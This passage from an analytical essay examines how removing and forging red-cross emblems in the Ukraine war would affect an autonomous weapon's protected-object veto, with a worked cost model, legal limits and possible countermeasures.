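A Russian military doctor makes the same accusation against Ukraine in TASS's *Ukraine targets medics and journalists as priorities*. The doctor's unit leaves its medics and evacuation vehicles unmarked. TASS is a Russian state agency with an interest in blaming Ukraine, but the account suggests that some medics on both sides see the emblem as a danger.

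They may be right, but the available figures can't show whether the emblem attracts fire. RFE/RL reports that the World Health Organization had confirmed 1,940 attacks on Ukrainian health care by August 2024, more than it had documented in any other humanitarian emergency. That total does not separate marked targets from unmarked ones, and drones hit both. The Ukrainian Red Cross describes a drone that destroyed a marked vehicle in Vilniansk while its crew was giving first aid nearby. Researchers would have to compare how often marked and unmarked vehicles are hit on similar roads.

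The medics in these reports blame an enemy who recognises the emblem and attacks because of it, whereas the problem in the fable would be an enemy who has seen too many false emblems. Removing the emblem may make sense against an enemy who targets it, but it also takes away the protection a recogniser could give against a more careful army or an honest mistake.

The wounded suffer much of the harm when evacuation becomes a target. The Kyiv Independent reports that soldiers carrying an injured comrade are prime targets for drones, and that some of the wounded wait days, or more than a month, for evacuation.

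### When would a commander switch the veto off?

Forgery might lead an army to abandon its recogniser, as the example of 1,000 attacks illustrates. With no forgeries, the recogniser vetoes 9 attacks on protected objects and wrongly vetoes about 20 lawful ones. Suppose a commander considers striking a protected object ten times as bad as losing a lawful strike. The 9 correct vetoes then justify losing up to 90 lawful strikes. Since about 20 are lost even without forgery, the commander will tolerate about 70 more false vetoes from forged emblems before switching the recogniser off.

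It takes slightly more than 70 forged emblems to cause 70 extra false vetoes. The recogniser detects 90% of the forgeries, and it would have wrongly vetoed 2% of those attacks anyway, so each forged emblem adds 0.88 false vetoes on average. If *w* is the weight that the commander gives to a protected object, the limit is:

**forged emblems tolerated = (9 × *w* − 20) ÷ 0.88**

With *w* = 10, this gives about 80 forged emblems. The last column of the table shows the case where half of the protected objects no longer display emblems and the recogniser cannot identify those objects any other way. The recogniser's correct vetoes then fall from 9 to 4.5.

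| Weight of a protected object | Forged emblems tolerated if all protected objects are marked | Forged emblems tolerated if half are marked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None: the veto is already off | None: the veto is already off |
| 5 | 28 | 3 |
| 10 | 80 | 28 |
| 20 | 182 | 80 |
| 50 | 489 | 233 |
| 100 | All 990 lawful targets | 489 |

The answer depends heavily on how many lost strikes a commander considers as bad as hitting one hospital, a weight that nobody can measure. A commander who sets it at 100 would keep the veto on even if the enemy painted a red cross on every lawful target, while one who sets it at two would never have switched it on. The answer also depends on how often unexpected protected objects turn up. If they turned up in only one of every 1,000 attacks instead of ten, the weight would have to exceed 22 for the veto to be worth having.

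Removing emblems and forging them reinforce each other. At a weight of 10, the commander tolerates 80 forgeries when every protected object carries an emblem, but 28 when only half of them do. Once the veto is off, real medics gain even less from displaying the emblem, so more of them may remove it.

The forgers also lose, because a false cross no longer protects them once weapons ignore it. A disciplined enemy might keep its forgeries below the limit. But each truck crew gains by painting its own cross, and separate armed groups are unlikely to agree on a quota. If forgeries exceed the limit and the veto is switched off, weapons hit about nine more protected objects in every 1,000 attacks.

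### Why the law asks a different question

Under this calculation, a commander may trade a hospital for enough successful strikes, which the law of war does not allow. A commander attacking a military target may weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, but may not attack a protected hospital because sparing it would be inconvenient. Eighty false crosses elsewhere do not change the legal status of a real clinic, which never depended on its emblem.

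The model also averages over 1,000 attacks, whereas the duty to verify a target applies to each one. The law lets a commander switch off a useless recogniser, but the one in the example still catches nine out of ten protected objects when the commander gives up on it. The commander would need a good reason not to have a person review its vetoes instead.

Lost strikes still matter legally because many states take military considerations into account when they decide what is feasible. A commander who loses 90 strikes therefore has a stronger case for changing the system than one who loses 20. Those losses are a reason to look for a better check, but they do not justify attacking without one.

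### What could slow the race?

In the example, penalties would only have to keep the number of forgeries below about 80. But national laws have gaps. The Swiss Institute of Comparative Law finds that misuse is more likely to go unpunished where the rules are piecemeal, where a single rule covers only trademarks or military offences, or where it is unclear which agency is responsible. Even a good law may not deter a driver who expects a drone within the hour. It is more likely to deter a commander who is considering ordering false crosses for a whole convoy, since there would be witnesses to the order.

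Another possibility is a marking that its owners can withdraw after misuse, as an authority can revoke a digital key. Nobody can revoke a painted cross. The closest equivalent is for an army's medical service to switch temporarily to another recognised emblem, for example from the cross to the crystal. Rolle and Lafontaine advise great caution. The service must consider the safety of other medical teams in the area, and the change may confuse enemy soldiers. Switching would also not delay a forger for long, because the forger could paint the new emblem too.

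The ICRC's digital emblem so far marks only computer systems. The ICRC reports that the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, has pledged to support it.

Planners could usually detect forged emblems within 100 attacks, without waiting for 1,000, by watching the logs for a jump in vetoes. If the enemy paints emblems on 100 of every 990 lawful targets, the recogniser makes about 12 vetoes per 100 attacks instead of three. If vetoes occur independently, a rule of investigating whenever there are eight or more per 100 attacks would raise a false alarm about 1% of the time and detect the forgery campaign about 90% of the time. A force carrying out 50 attacks a day would have enough data for this test in two days.

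Galliott and Scholz's design, in which the weapon responds only to objects that planners did not expect, could then remove the known forgeries from the count. If planners identified half of the false emblems before each attack, the commander could tolerate about 160 forgeries instead of 80. If they identified 90%, the limit would rise to about 800. But planners will sometimes mistake a real clinic for a fake. If they dismissed one real emblem in ten as fake, the limit of 160 would fall to about 140, and the weapon would strike roughly one more protected object in every 1,000 attacks.

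A recogniser could also rely less on emblems. Hinck and colleagues suggest that weapons should recognise wounded or surrendering people from their condition and posture, which would move some of the responsibility from the people who need protection to the attacker. This would help medics' patients even if the medics had taken off their crosses. But it would also start a new arms race, because a soldier waiting in ambush may lie as still as a wounded one, and anyone can pretend to be hurt.
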